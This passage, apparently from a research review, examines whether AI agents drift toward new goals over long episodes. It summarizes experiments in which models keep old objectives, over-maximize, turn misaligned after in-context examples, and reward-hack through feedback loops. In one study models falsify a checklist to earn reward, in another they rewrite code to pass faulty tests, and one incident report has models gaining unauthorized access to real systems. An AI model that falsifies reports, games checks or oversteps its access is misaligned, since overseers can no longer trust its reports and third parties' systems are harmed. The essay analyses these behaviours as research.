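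In a further experiment, Menon and colleagues had an agent trade for profit for 15 steps and then, without announcing the change, rewrote its system prompt to ask for low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3 and the non-reasoning Claude consistently kept trading for profit, although only their own past trades and the opposing messages in the simulation now favored it.

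This comes close to storing an objective in the context, because a copy of the agent with the new prompt and an empty history would presumably have cut emissions. However, the system prompt had assigned the profit goal earlier in the same run, so the agents kept an old objective rather than forming a new one. The experiment also didn't test whether they would find other ways to make a profit if the usual ones stopped working.

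Weak adherence to system prompts does not fully explain drift. When a user message contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3 followed the system prompt more often than Gemini or the non-reasoning Claude did, but it was less resistant to drift than those models in several of the other experiments. Preliminary results from a second simulation, in which agents ranked emergency-room patients, suggest that the effect of an inherited history depends heavily on the task.

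### From balancing to maximizing

In the trading task, someone is always arguing for the other goal. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku without that pressure, on tasks in which maximizing is a mistake. In one, the model had to keep two quantities near a target of 100 for 100 steps. At each step it chose how much to add to each quantity, and random changes then moved both up or down. It earned a reward of 1 for each unit added. If a quantity strayed more than 10 from its target, the penalty was ten times the distance.

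Both models mostly succeeded when the task had only one quantity. With two, they often began well and then let one grow far above its target. By step 31 of one run with GPT-4o mini, the second quantity was 309 above its target. From then on the model added 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35, and apart from a few interruptions kept raising the amount by five until it added 325 at step 99. The quantity was then almost 11,000 above its target, so the model received a reward of 325 and a penalty of about 110,000.

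Pihlakas and Kuriakose observe that such failures resemble a runaway optimizer. But a model that had acquired the goal of adding as much as possible could have added a million at once, because the task put no cap on the amount. In another run, the amounts rose to about 10 and then fell by one each step, from 9 to 3, while the quantity was still more than 200 above its target. A model with that goal would have had no reason to reduce the amounts. Both runs look more like a model continuing a series of numbers.

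The same is true of a task in which a model divided ten units per step between two totals, each with diminishing returns. With a hint to keep the totals balanced, GPT-4o mini split the units 5 and 5, then 4 and 6, and so on to 0 and 10, and from then on gave everything to the second total. In a run without the hint, Claude 3.5 Haiku ended with totals of 1,076 and 154. By then, another unit would have earned about seven times as much in the smaller total as in the larger one.

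Pihlakas and Kuriakose consider several explanations for the failures. The models may imitate their own recent actions, fall back on maximization when uncertain, or have learned in training to add up rewards in a way that favors extremes. The paper illustrates types of failure with selected runs and does not report how often each type occurs. The instructions were still in the context when the runs went wrong, and the context window was far from full. The model didn't need the history to choose well, so running a fresh copy without it would be a simple test of whether the history caused the failures.

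### Misaligned answers after a few examples

Examples in a context can also affect answers that have nothing to do with them. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misaligned in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) found that examples in the prompt can do this without changing the weights. After 16 narrow examples, models from the Gemini, Kimi-K2, Grok and Qwen families gave misaligned answers to harmless, unrelated questions 1% to 24% of the time, depending on the model and the subject of the examples. Two examples were sometimes enough to cause misaligned answers. Larger models were usually more susceptible, and explicit reasoning did not reliably prevent the effect.

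Afonin and colleagues explain this as a conflict between a model's safety objectives and its tendency to follow its context. Telling the models to put safety first made misaligned answers rarer, and telling them to follow the context made such answers more common. This suggests that the models were imitating the sort of speaker who would have given the earlier answers. A single answer also isn't enough to tell whether a model has a harmful goal. But even imitation could build up over an agent's episode, because every bad answer the agent writes becomes another example in its context.

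### Optimization by a feedback loop

An agent's outputs can also move steadily in one direction because the world responds to them. *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, a dissertation from the University of California, Berkeley, describes how feedback loops in ordinary deployment can produce optimization with harmful side effects, even without an explicit training signal, and calls this in-context reward hacking. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) summarizes an experiment on such loops by a separate group led by Alexander Pan. A model repeatedly rewrote tweets to get more engagement from simulated users, and the tweets also became more toxic.

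This does not require gradient descent inside the network. Suppose an agent writes two new versions of a post each day, one slightly more informative and one slightly angrier. It publishes both and starts the next day from whichever attracted more readers. If anger attracts more readers than information does, the post will be ten steps angrier after ten days and no more informative. The model only has to write variations on the post in its context, because readers' choices determine which version it starts from next.

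The loop as a whole optimizes for attracting readers, and the anger is a side effect. If the user asked for a popular post, the agent is still pursuing the objective it was given, but without the limits the user took for granted.

The feedback can also come from a second copy of the model. Jane Pan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 edit 23 college application essays in five rounds. Another copy of GPT-3.5 scored each draft from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements. Its scores rose well above those of human graders, who thought the essays got worse in the last round. The gap was smaller with GPT-4.

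The researchers suspect that the author and the judge share blind spots, so the essays drift toward faults that neither copy notices. But the researchers also had another copy of the model score each essay without seeing the conversation, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. A fixed blind spot should have misled that copy too. The gap between the judge and the humans also became statistically insignificant when the author and the judge could see different amounts of the history. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from the judge scoring differently as it read more of the conversation.

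### Repeated attempts with reflection

Through repeated feedback, an agent can also find strategies that it would almost never try in a single attempt. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI models a checklist for an expensive experiment that was already running. Some items the model should have completed were undone, and it was too late to do them. In one variant, the model could earn a high reward only by editing the checklist to make these items look complete. After each failure, the model saw its reward, wrote a reflection on how to do better, and tried again with all of this in its context.

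GPT-4o mini never falsified the checklist in 10,000 separate attempts, but it did so in 2% of the runs with reflection. For GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview, the rate rose from just above zero to as much as 97%. Extra attempts alone cannot explain the result for GPT-4o mini. A strategy that never appears in 10,000 attempts probably has at most a 0.03% chance of appearing in any one attempt, so it would appear in no more than about 0.3% of runs with ten independent attempts.

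In one transcript, a model already fine-tuned on two easier tasks of this kind first reported honestly that the list was incomplete. After one reflection, it planned to claim that the list was complete, and it did so on the second attempt.

The prompt told the model that it was in training and that a reward would score its answers, and each failure came with a request to improve, so the aim of getting a higher reward did not come from the episode. During the episode, the model learned that honesty earned a low reward and that a false report might earn a high one. Kwon and colleagues found that reward labels had little effect on later attempts, but their models mostly did not have to write out what a low reward implied. Here the model wrote out its plan for the next attempt in its reflection.

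The experiment left no honest way to earn the reward, so it cannot show how often reflection leads to cheating when honest work is also rewarded. The most extreme option was to rewrite the code that computes the reward. Reflection alone never led GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini to do that, but GPT-4o mini did in rare cases after the researchers also fine-tuned it on successful attempts at the other tasks.

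### Faulty tests

In *COBALT*'s experiments with incorrect tests, the models never saw a reward. For each of 184 programming problems, Chen and colleagues swapped the expected outputs of two tests, so a correct program would fail both, and showed the models one failing test before each revision. The table gives the percentage of programs that were actually correct, by number of revisions.

| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
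|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.4 | 71.4 | 79.7 | 73.4 | 79.5 | 78.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.9 | 60.5 | 59.7 | 55.3 | 55.5 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.7 | 34.3 | 34.7 | 34.2 | 34.5 | 34.7 |

GPT-5 tended to change its program to satisfy the latest test, and often undid the change when a correct test failed next. These reversals are hard to reconcile with a lasting new objective. Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often accumulated errors.

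Chen and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the harmful changes, after checking that it agreed with their own judgment in 47 of 50 cases. For most models, 40% to 70% of these changes produced a program that solved a different problem. One task was to find the least a shopper must pay if they can steal items while the cashier scans others. A faulty test listed 0 as the correct answer in a case where stealing was impossible. The revised program allowed the shopper to skip the checkout.

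Chen and colleagues describe such changes as a form of goal drift and raise the possibility that models covertly pursue a different objective. A mistaken belief explains the changes at least as well. The researchers observe that models often conclude from the faulty test that they misread the problem, and a model that believes this may still be trying to solve the problem its user set.

How much a model trusts tests also depends on its training. Qwen3 8B made 229 harmful changes before reinforcement learning with correct tests and 855 after it. When the training also included faulty tests, the model made 85.

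### Systematic or incoherent failures

If long episodes gave agents wrong goals, one might expect the agents to fail in consistent ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested how consistent failures are by running each task many times, usually at least 30, and splitting the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average result and the right one. Variance measures how widely the results scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer is 0. A model that always answers 10 has a squared error of 100, all of it from bias. A model that answers 10 half the time and −10 the other half has the same average squared error, all of it from variance. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance.

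Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions. Failures were more incoherent on tasks where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. This is partly because harder tasks take longer, but the pattern also held between shorter and longer attempts at the same task, even though the two groups had similar accuracy. Larger Qwen3 models failed more coherently than smaller ones on easy questions, and somewhat less coherently on the hardest, though that trend was noisy.

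The same study trained transformers to imitate an optimizer. The optimizer was a hand-written program that took fixed-length steps downhill on a bowl-shaped loss, which curved up to 50 times more steeply in some directions than in others. The transformers learned to predict the program's next step from the current position, written out in digits. In the test, each transformer took the steps it predicted. Larger transformers got closer to the minimum, but bias shrank much faster than variance as size increased. Incoherence rose over the steps at every size, although it leveled off sooner in the smaller models.

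Hägele and colleagues conclude that these models learn the correct objective faster than they learn to pursue it steadily over many steps. This optimization takes place in the model's outputs and follows an objective fixed during training, unlike the inner learning processes in earlier sections. The experiment shows that it is hard to keep optimizing over many steps when each step starts from the model's own slightly wrong output.

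The researchers offer two reasons to expect incoherence. Very few of the ways a system could behave amount to optimizing a fixed loss, and errors accumulate unless something corrects them. The first reason is weak for agents, because developers train them hard to finish long tasks. The strength of the second depends on whether the setting lets the agent correct its errors. When several answers to a question were averaged, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but an agent usually can't undo its actions and average over several attempts. Rereading its instructions or checking its work can also help it recover.

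These results are weaker evidence about acquired goals than they seem, because the measure compares separate runs. Suppose an agent in the balancing task gives everything to the first total in half of its runs and everything to the second in the other half. The average result is balanced, so the measure would attribute the whole error to variance, even though the agent pursued only one total in each run. An objective that forms during an episode depends on what happens in that episode, so it would probably differ from run to run and count as incoherence. The results are better evidence against the agent having the same wrong goal in every run.

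Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks whose scores matched what people wanted from the models. They expect that bias could come to dominate as models improve when training rewards the wrong thing.

### Reckless pursuit of an assigned task

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

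Anthropic identified two kinds of misalignment. One was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. The other was biased reasoning, in which the models disregarded or misread signs that the systems were real. The company found no evidence that any model had a goal beyond its exercise or tried to hide what it was doing. In some cases, a model tried to stop the task.

Anthropic showed fresh copies of a model individual results from its run, without the preceding context. The copies were much more likely than the original to recognize signs that the system was real. The preceding context had apparently led the model to interpret evidence in a way that favored continuing the task. When Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

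Anthropic was assessing its own models, and METR has agreed to investigate independently. On the evidence so far, the models kept pursuing their assigned task and were too willing to do harm to complete it. This behavior is not a sign that they had acquired a different goal.
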